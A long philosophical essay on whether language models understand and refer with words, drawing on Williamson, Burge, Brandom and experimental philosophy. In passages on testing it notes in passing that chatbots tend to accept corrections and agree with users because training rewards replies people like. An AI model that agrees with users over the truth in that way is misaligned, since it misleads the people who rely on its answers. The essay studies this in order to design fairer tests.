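A strange theory of sofas does not challenge the simplest truths, such as "Every vixen is a female fox" or, safer still, "Every vixen is a vixen". Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that someone could understand any sentence, even one of these, and still reject it. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes on his argument, states the principle he attacks as "Necessarily, anyone who understands S assents to it."

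Williamson describes two speakers who don't accept that every vixen is a vixen. Peter believes that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he has fallen for a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Stephen has no doubts about foxes, but he has a theory of vague words on which some claims about borderline cases are neither true nor false. Since "Every vixen is a vixen" covers those cases too, he concludes that it is neither true nor false.

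Peter and Stephen can have a mistaken theory of the word "every" and still understand it, without giving it a new meaning. We can imagine that both have published articles on its logic, insist on using it in its ordinary English sense, and talk like anyone else when they ask whether every guest has arrived.

The logician Vann McGee is a real example. Many philosophers think that to understand "if" you must accept the rule called modus ponens, which takes you from "If A then B" and "A" to "B". McGee published what he took to be counterexamples. Shortly before the American election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

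> If the winner is a Republican, then if Reagan loses, Anderson will win.
>
> The winner will be a Republican.

Modus ponens then gives "If Reagan loses, Anderson will win", which they had no reason to believe, since Carter was running second. Most logicians still accept modus ponens, and Williamson assumes for the sake of argument that they are right. Even so, it would be absurd to say that McGee doesn't know what "if" means.

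A defender of the principle might say that Peter and Stephen are disposed to accept the sentence deep down. Williamson replies that nothing we say to them need ever change their minds. If some part of their brains does incline them to accept the sentence, that is a fact about how human brains happen to work, and it doesn't follow that everyone who understands the sentence must be like that. They haven't made a performance error either, since they are attentive and sober and have thought about the sentence for longer than most people ever will.

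Williamson and Burge disagree about how well such speakers understand their words. Burge says the arthritis patient understands "arthritis" incompletely. Williamson's speakers are experts, and he credits them with full understanding despite their odd views. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, agrees with him that one isolated disagreement doesn't show a lack of understanding, because a speaker's normal use of the word elsewhere can make up for it. But Williamson goes further and says that understanding doesn't depend on beliefs at all, and that people lack it when they have too little causal contact with the practice of using the word. Wikforss objects that two people can share a concept without any contact, and that contact helps only if it is already communication, which presupposes understanding. Wikforss concludes that a speaker needs enough of the right beliefs, but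 no particular one. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, a paper on the same argument, suggests being sceptical of Williamson's wider conclusions about philosophy.

 

### Tests with a decisive question

Suppose a tester decides that a model doesn't understand "vixen" if it answers no to "Is every vixen a female fox?" Williamson's speakers would fail this test. McGee would fail a test for "if" that required accepting modus ponens, and the arthritis patient would fail a test that asked whether arthritis can occur in the thigh, although he could answer most other questions about the disease. If these people understand their words, even imperfectly, no single answer is necessary for understanding.

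A wrong answer can still be evidence that a speaker doesn't understand a word. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who understand "vixen" would reject the sentence, along with half of those who don't. A rejection then cuts the odds that the speaker understands the word by a factor of 50. If we had heard someone use it well for years and put the odds at 1,000 to 1, they fall to 20 to 1, and we should conclude that the speaker understands the word but holds an odd view. If we had heard the speaker use it only once or twice and put the odds at 10 to 1, they fall to 1 to 5, and the speaker probably doesn't understand it.

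So a tester who gets a strange answer should ask more questions. Peter will also deny that there are any vixens, and he can explain what a vixen would be if there were one. A model that rejects the sentence in three samples out of ten and accepts it in the other seven isn't basing its answers on a theory like his. Its explanations are also weaker evidence than Peter's, because a chatbot can usually produce a plausible defence of either answer.

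### Do a model's words refer?

The patient has the concept of arthritis despite a mistake about it. A chatbot has a different handicap, since it may have read every textbook on arthritis but has never had joints. Social externalism gives some reason to think that this doesn't matter. A rheumatologist with healthy joints has the concept, and a layperson can borrow it from the rheumatologist. If a chatbot changes how it uses the word when experts correct it, perhaps it can borrow the concept as well. Other theories tie what a system represents to the job it does. On these theories, a network that only continues text may need to track only words, but a chatbot that decides which patients need a doctor has to track the condition of their joints.

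Mandelkern and Linzen make a more direct argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). In their example, Luke first encounters the name "Peano" in a false sentence. In one retelling, the sentence credits Giuseppe Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. He has therefore referred to Peano, even though he knows nothing true about him beyond trivialities, such as that people call him "Peano". They conclude that reference depends on a word's natural history, the causal chain linking a community's use of the word to the thing it names.

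Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the forms of words can't learn what they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen answer a narrower question, whether a model's words refer. They point out that the training text is more than bare forms, because people wrote it and used "Peano" to refer to Peano. If a speaker also needs an intention to follow the community's use, they think it must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply in defense of internalism, which holds that meaning is in the speaker's mind.

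### Chains of names

Kripke held that a name begins with something like a baptism and passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear about Napoleon and name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you have started a new chain.

As far as anyone knows, models have no intentions. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Steffen Koch argues that they don't need any. People must intend to keep using a name as others do because they could choose to use it for something else. Models can't make that choice, and developers build them to use words as the training text does, so their design guarantees the continuity that intentions guarantee in people.

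Mitchell Green objects to the claim that models use words in "just the same way" as people. He says that models learn from the statistics of text, which doesn't seem to be how people learn, and that they can't do everything people do with words, such as apologising or saying that a beach ball they can see is red. Koch replies, it seems rightly, that he was talking about continuity of use, not psychology, and that someone who can't apologise can still refer to Napoleon.

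Green proposes that grammatical competence is enough for a speaker's words to refer. Someone who repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only which word is the noun and which is the verb, has produced words that refer to dogs. Dust that settled in the same pattern would not refer to anything. Koch answers that a speaker must at least intend to produce a sentence of the language. A cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go", even if the person coughing has perfect grammar. And if Koch invents the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, he hasn't referred to that person.

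*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also disagrees with Koch, but for a different reason. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books say. It concludes that a model doesn't join the chain, and that its words have meaning because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of its training, which is weak evidence, though the basic description is accurate. The comparison with counting seems too harsh, because a trained model can often reproduce what people said about Peano, which a count of "and" can't do.

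### The case for meaningless outputs

All these defences rely on no intentions, or only very slight ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this can't work. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intention, and that models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible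 languages, and something has to connect the speaker with one of them. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains why she said "bat".

They allow that the community limits what a speaker can mean. Sita can't go to Toronto and use "boot" for the back of a car without misleading people. They disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about whether a history of use is enough without an intention to join it. Luke defers to the page he read because he acquired a concept from it, and that concept explains his later uses of "Peano". They say a model acquires no such concept.

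Their evidence for the second premise comes from how models work. The software that splits text into tokens does so using frequent strings of characters, which needn't be units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same code whether the word means the animal or the club. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict them. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and a network trained on text gets no signal that its data are language.

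The point about "bat" holds only where text enters the network. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the network represents "bat" differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This shows that a model can separate the two senses, but separating them is not enough to count as intending one of them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger point about names that many people share. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a system's word can denote whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received in training. On that view, if a boxer is the main source for "Muhammad", a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. So causal history alone doesn't pick out the right man, but it isn't obvious that only an intention could. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and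 son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message is about one of them because the bank's system links it to a form he filled in.

They also imagine a community whose language, English*, looks exactly like English but has quite different meanings. A model trained on its text would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. They use this to argue that outputs are not causally sensitive to whether people can understand them, and the argument succeeds. If it also showed that the outputs mean nothing, it would show the same of the arthritis patient's words. He has the same inner history in two communities, yet Burge concludes that his words mean different things in each.

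If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out an English sentence. We read the trail as though a competent speaker had written it, and they call the meaning we supply "ersatz". With a chatbot, this pretence often leads us to true beliefs. So a tester can still mark its answers even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, but the marks apply to the sentences as we read them.

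### Whether a model belongs to the community

Deference also requires a community to defer to, and Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doubts that models belong to one. Members of a linguistic community can talk cooperatively, which involves taking each other's aims in the conversation seriously and being owed the same in return. You owe someone an apology if you walk off while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close its window while it is replying. Almotahari infers that models can't speak cooperatively and so aren't members.

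Very young children are a problem for this argument. Almotahari accepts that they can't hold cooperative conversations in this sense. Yet a two-year-old who says "Grandma" is surely talking about her grandmother, and most people would count her as a junior member of the community.

Almotahari holds that the arthritis patient isn't competent with the concept of arthritis, because he doesn't understand what it is to have the disease. The patient can still think about arthritis, because he belongs to a community that has the concept. On Almotahari's view, language models aren't competent with concepts and don't belong to such a community either.

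### Public meaning and private understanding

If Almotahari is wrong about membership and "arthritis" in a chatbot's reply does mean arthritis, a tester who marks "Arthritis can spread to the thigh" as false has a good answer to anyone who says that the model was speaking truly in its own dialect. But the patient's word also meant arthritis, and he misunderstood it. Luke could refer to Peano after reading one false sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, though the photocopier doesn't understand pesticides. If a word can have its public content when its producer understands little or nothing, we learn very little about a model's competence from the fact that its word has that content.

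Wikforss would resist this separation. Wikforss starts from a minimal view of understanding, on which anyone who means arthritis by "arthritis" understands the word, and it is hard to say what fuller understanding would add. But accepting this view would only change what we call "understanding". Conceptual competence would still come in degrees, and a tester would still have to find out how much a speaker has.

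Sawyer's distinction helps with that, because it suggests scoring classification and explanation separately. The man with the religious theory would score well on classifying sofas and badly on explaining what they are. The model that defines a haiku correctly but then accepts the dog poem would show the reverse. Sawyer ties a person's grasp of a concept to the ability to apply it, so on that account the model's good definition can't make up for its bad classifications.

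Norms also change, so an answer key based on them has to be updated. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) suggest in *Technohybridism* that model outputs have no authority of their own but may shift a community's semantic norms when people and institutions keep reusing those outputs.

Testers could also look at how a model responds to correction, since the patient's response to his doctor is part of why it seems natural to say that he meant arthritis all along. A chatbot will often accept a correction, but this may be because developers train chatbots to give replies that people like, and people often like agreement. A fair test would therefore include false corrections, such as a user's claim that arthritis affects only the thigh. It would also check whether a true correction changes the model's answers to related questions, such as whether a muscle can be arthritic, which the patient could probably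 answer correctly after talking to his doctor.

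## The parrot that says "red": must a concept user answer for what it says?

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot never squawks at green things, and it can sort coloured cards better than a colour-blind person. Most people would still hesitate to say that it has the concept of red. The philosopher Robert Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, thinks they are right. The noise means nothing to the parrot, which doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that a red thing can't be green all over.

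Reliable responses are too common to amount to concepts. Iron rusts in damp air but not in dry air, so in a sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds, but nobody thinks iron has the concept of dampness. The parrot had to learn its response, but Brandom doesn't think learning makes the difference. He asks us to imagine a wand with a light that comes on whenever we point it at something "grivey". We try it out and find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, and that dogs and microphones aren't. We could then label things as grivey without making a mistake, and still have no idea what we had found out about them.

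We don't know what follows if a thing is grivey. Someone who clears out an attic and finds red, yellow and green stickers on the boxes is in the same position until she learns that the owner put red on boxes to throw out, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes to look through. Brandom takes this point from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

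Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can tell you that a red ball is coloured and that drivers should stop at a red light. A text-only chatbot has the opposite weakness, since it can't sort coloured cards. If the parrot lacked only a grasp of what follows from "red", many chatbots would have the concept. But Brandom also thinks that to claim something is to make yourself responsible for it, and it is much less clear that a chatbot can do that.

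### Keeping score

On Brandom's account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which means others may hold her to the claim and to whatever follows from it. She is entitled to the commitment if she has a good enough reason for it. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. To understand what someone has said, you have to know what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements as they talk, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

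For example, Nadia looks into a cupboard and says "The ball is red." Omar, in the next room, counts her as committed to the claim that the ball is red, and so to the claim that it isn't green all over. He also counts her as entitled to say so, since people can usually tell a ball's colour by looking. Then he remembers that the cupboard has a red bulb, which would make a white ball look red, and he tells her. Nadia can defend her claim by saying that she saw the same ball in the garden that morning. If she has no such defence, she should withdraw the claim.

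| What happens | What Omar holds Nadia to | Does he think she is entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia says the ball is red | It is red, so it is coloured and not green all over | Yes |
| Omar mentions the red bulb | The same | Not until she answers him |
| *Either* she says she saw it in the garden | The same, and that she saw it there | Yes |
| *Or* she takes it back | No longer that it is red | The question lapses |

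If Nadia says "I take it back" but then puts the ball in the box for red toys because of its colour, she hasn't given up the claim, because she is still relying on it.

She can also be committed to things she has never thought of. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, stresses Brandom's distinction between the commitments a speaker acknowledges and those that follow from her words combined with other facts. If the only red ball in the house belongs to the dog, Omar can hold Nadia to the claim that the dog's ball is in the cupboard, even if she doesn't know there is a dog.

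Omar can also use what Nadia told him as a premise in his own reasoning, and send anyone who doubts it back to her. He could also learn from the parrot that something was red, but only as he might from a photocell, because the squawk reliably goes with red things. Brandom calls Nadia's kind of report testimony, and the parrot's squawk a label.

### The inferences people draw and the ones they should draw

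Brandom's account is a normative form of inferentialism, the view that a concept's content lies in the inferences it takes part in. Other philosophers and psychologists leave out the norms and think a concept's content depends on its conceptual role, meaning how a thinker's inner states actually lead to one another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued early on that language models have concepts in this sense.

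One of their examples is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a smell as one. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. A network whose states for stamps, letters, payment and delivery relate to one another in this way has acquired an important part of the concept, even if it has never received a picture of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes.

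They say that models, unlike parrots, have "rich, causal, and structured internal states". Brandom would agree that the parrot lacks the right inferences, so on both accounts it lacks the concept. The accounts differ when a thinker infers badly.

Muhammad uses Brandom's example about berries. A red raspberry is usually ripe, but a red blackberry is unripe, because ripe blackberries are black. Suppose a man who has only ever picked raspberries sees a red berry that he knows is a blackberry. He infers that it is ripe, when the proper inference is that it is unripe. If his concepts depend only on the inferences he makes, it is hard to say why this is a mistake and not a slightly unusual concept of ripeness. Smith's dropped 1 raised the same difficulty. On Brandom's account, calling the berry a red blackberry commits the man to its being unripe, whatever he goes on to think.

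Someone who reasons badly has still made an inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) compares bad inferences with visual illusions, since someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing a stick. So a model's bad inferences don't show that it isn't inferring.

Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the man's concept of ripeness is close enough to everyone else's. They claim only that models approximate human concepts, and they think that concepts grow richer by degrees, as the concept of water did when people discovered its chemical composition. But being close to what people infer isn't the same as being right. To show that models are becoming more like people, Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that larger models share more of our tendency to let the subject matter of an argument influence our logic. Many people would accept this argument, for instance:

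> All roses are flowers.
>
> Some flowers fade quickly.
>
> So some roses fade quickly.

The conclusion is believable, but it doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. A model that accepts the argument is closer to the human conceptual role but further from the proper inference. To score the model, a tester has to decide whether the answer key should follow the human role or the proper inference.

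### Does training with feedback make a model a participant?

In the second stage of a chatbot's training, people judge its answers, and some researchers think that this brings the model under norms. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the answer they prefer a higher score. Its error on each pair, called the loss, is:

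> loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, so training adjusts the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for answering too differently from before.

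The formula records which answer a person preferred, but not why. A rater may choose "The ball is red" because it is true or because the other answer was long-winded, and the loss is the same either way. A parent who tells a child "No, that's orange, look at it next to the tomato" gives a reason the child can dispute.

Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory suits language models because it doesn't begin with intentions. Brandom explains what thoughts are about through the norms of language, so we can apply his theory to a model without first settling whether the model has a mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think words need intentions to have meaning, reject this route along with conceptual roles in general. Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for a model, is a matter of consensus, which feedback helps to establish. But raters can share a misconception. If they all think red blackberries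 are ripe, feedback will teach the model to say so, even though red blackberries are unripe.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, also starts from norms, arguing that words get their meaning from conventions about correct and incorrect use, not from a mapping between words and things. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when the other islander asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Gubelmann replies that an octopus that had also listened to experts on fighting bears could give good advice without ever encountering a stick. Most people who know what a stick is couldn't give such advice.

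According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), Gubelmann holds that norms leave traces in the training text, and that models can in principle learn them. This seems right, but learning a norm doesn't bind the learner to it, just as a historian can learn the rules of duelling without being bound to fight anyone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) reports and rejects a stronger claim of Gubelmann's, that models take part in some norm-governed practices because of their training with feedback.

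Floridi and colleagues answer that people use models within these practices, but the models don't take part in them. Chess players use a clock under strict rules, but the clock isn't playing chess. When an answer gets a low score, training changes the network's weights. The network can't consider whether the score was deserved, and it isn't responsible for the answer. In Floridi and colleagues' view, that responsibility stays with the people who design, run and use the system.

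They discuss a case that fits this well. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved passengers that the airline didn't have, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In Brandom's terms, the tribunal attributed the commitment to Air Canada. But it is less obvious who is committed when someone at home asks a general-purpose chatbot about blackberries.

Floridi and colleagues also say that commitments presuppose conscious agency. The parrot example doesn't show this, and Brandom himself treats artificial understanding in computers without sentience as a prospect to investigate. A better reason for doubt is that something can be subject to a norm in different ways. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that feedback gives a model the function of producing truthful answers, because raters judge the answers partly by how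 things are in the world. The model can then fail at giving truthful answers, not only at predicting text. But a heart that beats irregularly also fails at its function, and we don't expect it to give reasons. Feedback may well give a model norms of this kind without making it answerable to anyone.

### Sapience without sentience

Some critics think that models don't respond to norms of inference at all. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends that paper's argument. A system can behave as a rule requires without following the rule, and Brandom calls the mistake of equating the two "regularism". Sambrotta thinks that a child learns to follow rules because adults treat what the child says as a commitment and correct it as one, whereas models learn only which words tend to go together. Sambrotta therefore calls their outputs "degenerate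 speech acts", which look like assertions but don't commit anyone to anything.

The claim about words going together describes the first stage of training better than the second. If raters reward true answers, a model can learn to prefer a true sentence to a more common false one, as Mollo and Millière's argument suggests. Sambrotta's claim that correcting a child involves more than this is more convincing. When you tell a child that a ball is orange, you expect her to stop calling it red, and you may be annoyed if she agrees but keeps calling it red.

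Sambrotta contrasts this position with recent proposals that sapience, or conceptual understanding, could exist without sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have. Sambrotta's example is Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience*, a 2026 paper that takes an inferentialist approach to language models. The parrot is sentient, but its feelings don't help it understand "red", so it is fair to ask why understanding should need them. Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, because they can't be committed or entitled to anything.

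Marchettoni (2025) argues that an AI system counts as a rational agent as long as it can give reasons for its claims and ask other speakers for theirs, however complex its network is. Schlangen (2022) adds a harder condition. On this view, language depends on standards that people can dispute and negotiate, and only those with normative status may rightfully take part.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* offers a compromise that distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts and repairs what it says in ways that keep a conversation on track. It owns them if it treats its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. Leighton thinks current models respond to norms but don't own them, and that this is enough for them to take part in language, though not as responsible agents. This seems to describe current chatbots better than either extreme does.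 It also fits the observation in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that a model's output can prompt scorekeeping by its reader, though the model keeps no score. A critic could still say that the normativity comes entirely from the reader, unless assessment by other people is enough to bring a model under norms.

### Looking for a commitment

A tester can begin by checking whether a model also affirms what follows from its claims. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. Anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France being a sovereign country, and can't coherently deny this without giving up the original claim.

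A model can do well on tests of coherence by rarely taking a position. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model never contradicts itself if it gives a low probability both to a conclusion and to its opposite. It might give 0.05 to "the ball is red", 0.05 to "the ball is not red" and the rest to "I can't tell". A test that checks only for contradictions could rank this model above one that takes a position and is sometimes wrong. The paper therefore adds a score for how far a model commits itself. This is a sensible correction, but a high probability isn't a commitment in Brandom's sense. If Nadia is certain that the ball is red but hasn't told anyone, Omar has nothing to hold her to.

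Muhammad looked for withdrawal in a single conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Muhammad first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that such companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad thinks it should have explained why exploitation calls only for regulation.

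The last prompt stipulated that, according to long-term studies, AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. Claude acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier answer, and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe and widespread harm. But it never said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how someone ought to revise a view but did not revise its own.

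That is a little harsh. Muhammad had made up the studies for the sake of argument, so "if" was reasonable. If Omar had only said "Suppose there were a red bulb in there", Nadia wouldn't have had to take anything back. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and that people often revise their views untidily too. We also can't tell from one conversation how often the model would answer this way, because another sample might have begun with "I was wrong". Even that would have been weak evidence of a commitment, because chatbots readily agree with their users.

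A better test would use many conversations and two kinds of challenge. In some conversations, the tester would tell the model about the red bulb. In others, the tester would object that it is Tuesday, which has no bearing on the ball's colour. A few turns later, the tester would ask which toy box the ball belongs in, without mentioning its colour. A model that withdrew its claim only after the relevant challenge, and then stopped relying on it, would be behaving like a person with a commitment.

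It would still be hard to say who held the commitment. Omar can hold Nadia tomorrow to what she said today. But when someone starts a new chat, the model's answers can't depend on the old one unless the software has kept a record of it. And if a model answers yes in seven conversations and no in three others, we can describe it as one inconsistent speaker or as ten speakers who disagree. Muhammad treats the three answers as coming from one speaker because people ordinarily treat a chatbot that way.

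### Is keeping score just more behaviour?

A defender of response-based tests could reply that when Nadia makes a claim, Omar objects and Nadia withdraws it, each step is a response that we could record. If keeping score is a pattern of such responses, then a model that produces the pattern keeps score, and Brandom's standard is only a more elaborate response-based test.

This is largely correct as a point about evidence. Omar can't inspect Nadia's normative status, so he relies on what she says and does. Sambrotta insists that a system's outputs alone can't show that it takes part in the practice, but what else do we rely on with people? We know that Nadia has a past and a reputation, and that she will be embarrassed if she turns out to be wrong. A tester could look for something comparable in a model, but none of these facts lets us observe a commitment directly.

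The objection fails as a point about what a commitment is, because people can get the score wrong. Suppose that someone replaced the red bulb with a white one last week, and Omar has forgotten. He will deny that Nadia is entitled to her claim, and she may even withdraw it, although she was entitled to it all along. A full record of how the two of them behaved towards each other would not show that she was entitled to it. But because Brandom distinguishes the correct score from the score people actually keep, he has to explain norms by appeal to further norms. Anyone who still wants to know what makes "plus" mean addition will ask what makes those norms the ones in force.

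The parrot example also supports only part of Brandom's account. It shows that reliable labelling isn't enough for having a concept, and that a concept user must be able to tell what follows from what. It doesn't show that a concept user must be responsible for its claims, because the parrot lacks both the inferences and the responsibility, and the missing inferences alone could explain why we hesitate to credit it with the concept. A system that drew the proper inferences about red things across a wide enough range of cases would have conceptual competence with "red", as we have been using the term, even if nobody could hold it responsible for what it said. A tester can therefore mark a model wrong for saying that a red blackberry is ripe without first deciding whether the model, its developer or nobody should answer for the mistake.

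## Surveys and similarity scores: can people's answers serve as the standard?

If a model calls a red blackberry ripe, a tester can check with any blackberry grower that the answer is wrong. Authorities on words such as "intentionally" or "funny" are harder to find. The obvious solution is to ask many people and treat the most common answer as correct. Some philosophers began running surveys like this in the early 2000s to investigate the concepts they study, and others argued that the method couldn't work. Much of what the two sides said also applies to studies that score language models by how closely their responses resemble people's.

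### A chairman and a psychopath

For the best-known survey, *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) questioned people in Central Park in New York. Some got a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Others got the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

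Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it. Most philosophers had assumed that whether you do something intentionally depends only on your state of mind, so they would have expected the same answer to both stories. Knobe's sample had only 78 people, according to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), which reran this and other studies on a GPT model. But the review *The Knobe Effect* lists successful repetitions with other side effects, in other cultures and at other ages.

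Shaun Nichols used a survey to test a theory about moral judgement, as Kauppinen reports in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (2007). According to the theory, our concept of a moral judgement includes the idea that anyone who sincerely makes one has some motivation to act on it. Nichols told undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. If the concept is whatever most people take it to be, the theory is false.

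Knobe was more careful in his original paper, where he wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". People might call side effects intentional when they aren't. But he later concluded that moral considerations play a part in people's concept of intentional action.

### What "we would say"

Philosophers often defend a theory by claiming that "we would say" something about an imaginary case. Nichols treated this as a prediction about what most people will answer. Kauppinen thinks it is shorthand for a claim about what people would say if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in conditions that kept them from making mistakes, and were influenced only by the meanings of the words. He calls answers that meet all three conditions robust intuitions. In his view, a survey collects surface intuitions, which may meet none of them.

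A survey might fail the second condition because someone stopped in a park may be in a hurry or may misread the story. How it might fail the third is less obvious. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, imagines a fit young man who hears his phone and walks across the living room to answer it. Many people would be reluctant to say that he tried to walk across the room, because we normally talk about trying only when there is some difficulty. But suppose an onlooker has good reason to believe that the man has a bad leg and won't make it. The onlooker doesn't know whether he will succeed, but does know that he is trying. Since the onlooker's doubts make no difference to the man, he must have been trying all along, even if it would normally be odd to say so.

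Fred Adams and Annie Steadman explained Knobe's result in a similar way. If you say that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, you suggest that he isn't to blame. People who want to blame him will therefore avoid saying it, whatever they think "intentionally" means.

Kauppinen's main argument is about the first condition. Competence means applying a concept correctly, so we can't identify the competent users until we know which applications are correct, which is what we were running the survey to find out. Kauppinen appeals to Kripke's example of skaddition, and adds that a whole community can be wrong. Even if everybody called something red, that might be a mistake by our own rules.

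Researchers can ask control questions to exclude people who don't understand. Jonathan Weinberg, Nichols and Stephen Stich did this in a survey about knowledge, to exclude anyone who used "know" to mean "feel certain". Kauppinen approves, but points out that they had already decided that feeling certain wasn't the relevant sense of "know". They couldn't have learned that from a survey, because they would have needed another control question to decide whose answers to count.

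Kauppinen also thinks disagreement among the respondents is a problem. About 15% of Nichols's students said that John doesn't understand that hurting people is wrong. If each answer reveals the concept of the person who gave it, the two groups have different concepts and don't actually disagree, like two people who use "bank" for different things. Kauppinen finds this absurd, because they plainly do disagree about John. So they must share a concept that one group has misapplied, and the percentages don't show which one.

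### Can better surveys meet the three conditions?

Kauppinen would replace the survey with a conversation in which a philosopher asks people for their reasons, offers comparisons and gives them a chance to change their minds. He adds that philosophers can often skip the conversation and reflect alone, since other speakers have been correcting philosophers' use of words for years.

In *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias ask why researchers couldn't hold these conversations with many people under controlled conditions and analyse the results. Philosophers who rely on their own conversations talk mostly to colleagues and students, and are liable to notice the answers that suit their theories.

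They also describe how existing surveys deal with inattention. Researchers check that people have understood the story, discard the answers of those who haven't, vary the order of the questions, and use samples large enough for individual slips to cancel out. But slips cancel out only if people make different ones. After a fair coin has come up heads several times, many people think that tails has become more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A bigger sample would only measure this mistake more precisely. As Ludwig says, we don't conclude from the mistake that their concept of probability is different from ours.

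Researchers have made some experimental progress on the third condition. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggested that people call the chairman's harm intentional because they assume that anything blameworthy must be intentional. If so, reminding them of ordinary recklessness should change their answers. To test this, researchers first asked people about a drunk driver who kills someone, and nearly everyone blamed the driver without saying that he had killed intentionally. The same participants then answered questions like Knobe's much as earlier participants had. This is good evidence against Mele's explanation. It is weaker evidence against Adams and Steadman's, because someone can know that blame doesn't require intention and still worry about seeming to let the chairman off.

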